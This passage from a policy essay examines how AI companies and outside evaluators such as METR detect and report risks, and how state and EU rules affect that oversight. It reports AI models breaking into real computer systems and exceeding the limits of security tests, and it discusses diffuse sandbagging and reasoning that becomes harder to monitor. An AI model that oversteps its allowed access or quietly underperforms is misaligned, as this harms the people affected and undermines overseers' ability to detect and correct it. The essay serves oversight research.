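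METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge of leniency. But in all three reviews described here, METR criticized the evidence in the company's risk reports and then agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been right each time, but a friendly evaluator might also write reviews like these, and a reader who sees only the conclusions can't tell which explanation is correct.

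In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether the evaluators' conclusions are sensible. This would also make it harder for companies to pick overly friendly evaluators. She thinks companies' safety claims are often too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should spend more of their time producing new evidence than checking claims.

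Even a fully independent evaluator may have no power to block a decision. The risk managers at the European mortgage bank could refuse a loan. METR can publish a critical review, which may embarrass Anthropic or persuade a regulator, but the company decides whether to release the model.

### What became of OpenAI's commitment

On September 12, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Less than a month later, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. NPR reported on October 9 that OpenAI still stood by the commitment.

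Anthropic announced six days later that METR's team had started work there. OpenAI's October statement renewed its promise and remains the clearest public evidence of where the commitment stands, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has begun work inside OpenAI on the terms Altman described. Until one does, nobody can say how much access the company will give in practice.

OpenAI had already given outsiders some access before Altman's promise. In August, METR and Redwood Research published what they called a "brief" investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models under a new reporting framework. Publishing such incidents lets outsiders learn from near misses, but OpenAI still chooses which ones to publish.

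An evaluator inside OpenAI would depend on employees to point out what to examine, and some may hesitate after the dismissals. The company could technically keep its promise by giving METR desks and laptops, but METR could still learn little if nobody feels safe talking to its staff.

### Quick harms that took months to find

The intrusions of summer 2026 appear to be an example of fast feedback. AI models broke into computers during tests, the victims or the developers noticed, and the companies began changing their practices within weeks. According to ifeng, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives who had prioritized the release date a few months earlier were now willing to miss it.

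But some incidents took much longer to come to light. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models got into real systems during security tests. An outside firm had built the tests, and a faulty setup connected the models to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when staff were gathering records to share with METR.

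About seven months passed between the intrusion and its discovery, even though the intrusion left a written record from the first day. Anthropic's staff found the missing case while preparing for an outsider's visit, much as the loan officers in Argentina corrected their ratings when a successor was about to look at them. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that an evaluator's upcoming visit can prompt staff to find problems before the evaluator reads anything.

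Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident were a single record, an evaluator who received a random million records would have had less than a 1 percent chance of getting any of the four. To find rare failures, evaluators need to search the company's records themselves or know which ones to ask for.

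The search also relied on an AI model to judge the conduct of earlier models from the same company. Gioino reports that Chan described the AI tools investigators used on the records of the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable". An automatic search can cover far more than people can read, but an unreliable tool may report no problems because it missed them.

Other failures were easier to see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took actions outside the limits of a security test in nine of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a tester would have had a 90 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once in ten runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the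 result doesn't show how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. A commentary on security matters in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to limit help with chemical and biological weapons. When a filter blocks nothing, it is hard to tell whether it has failed or had nothing to block, unless somebody regularly tests it with requests it should block.

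### Harms that may take years to show

Some of the most serious risks may leave no obvious record. Anthropic's August report covers what the company calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model would quietly do worse than it could across many tasks. A safety researcher who relied on such a model might get slightly disappointing results for years and blame the difficulty of the subject. Models that help build their successors could also pass on flaws that nobody notices until later models are much more capable.

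Companies can then make the same mistake as a division head who becomes confident after two years without visible harm. If a hidden flaw takes five years on average to cause visible harm and the company reports on its risks every six months, the harm has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing before the next report.

Jurkovic and colleagues give a reason to be careful about a clean safety record. They thought risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and those abilities are increasing. If the main protection was that last year's models couldn't do much damage, a board could learn little about next year's models from last year's record.

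How long such flaws stay hidden may depend on how readable the model's reasoning is. Developers can often read the steps a model writes down before it acts, and may see a harmful plan before it does damage. Korbak and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder with newer models and ask OpenAI not to make it worse. For this kind of risk, a decision about how to train a model can add more to the feedback delay than any change in reporting lines could remove.

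### Which condition each law changes

A company reporting to a government is in much the same position as an engineer reporting to her boss, because the government can restrict it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the test intrusions resulted mainly from the faulty setup and were not a sign of misaligned goals. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, the company named two alignment problems as well as the security failure. One was that its models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

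Lawmakers have started to require certain reports that used to be voluntary. The table shows which of the three structural conditions each rule affects.

| Rule | Coupling | Layers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Bars retaliation against risk staff for certain disclosures | Requires an anonymous internal channel, with reports to directors every quarter | Serious incidents go to the state within 15 days |
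| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Little change inside the company | Little change inside the company | Serious incidents go to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Adds an independent auditor | Gives outsiders a view that doesn't pass through management | An audit every year |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Signatories promise not to retaliate and, for many models, to use outside evaluators | Signatories assign responsibility for risk up to board level | Deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents |

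SB 53 comes closest to what the incentive view recommends. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a risk through the anonymous channel the law requires, which should help employees who stay silent because they expect no answer. Directors receive the reports and the company's responses, so a manager can't simply drop a warning. But the law protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. A programmer on another team who sees something alarming would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

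SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers disclosures to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. An employee who raises a concern with a METR evaluator working at the company may therefore have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general, even though the evaluator may understand the problem better. States could fix this by protecting what staff tell any evaluator the company has invited in.

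The deadlines for reporting incidents shorten only part of the delay. They start when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the seven months in which Anthropic didn't know about the January intrusion. California's definition of a serious incident also mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer. A model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside the definition, even though regulators could learn from such near misses.

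The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. As in Gujarat, how well these audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone repeats the auditor's tests.

The EU code is the broadest of the four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories are expected to promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk. This is hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company has a policy on retaliation much more easily than whether staff are afraid to challenge decisions.

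Under all of these rules, the company's leadership still decides whether to release a model. The rules may also have less effect on models that the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its safety policy contains no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

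### How to find out whether structure matters

Employees' failure to speak up about problems is easier to study at AI companies than at hospitals. AI companies' systems record what the models do in great detail, so researchers can find out what happened without relying on anyone to report it. They could search the records for incidents, identify the employees who saw them at the time, and find out how many said anything. Federal reviewers used a similar method to measure the harm that American hospitals had missed.

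Serious incidents are too rare to be used to compare reporting lines, but a company could stage harmless ones. It might plant records in which a model appears to break out of a test. Half of the employees who review these records would have a direct line to METR, and the others would report to their managers. If 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second reported the incident, about 160 employees would usually be enough to show that the difference wasn't due to chance. The company would have to tell staff in advance that such exercises take place, and METR would need to know which records were real.
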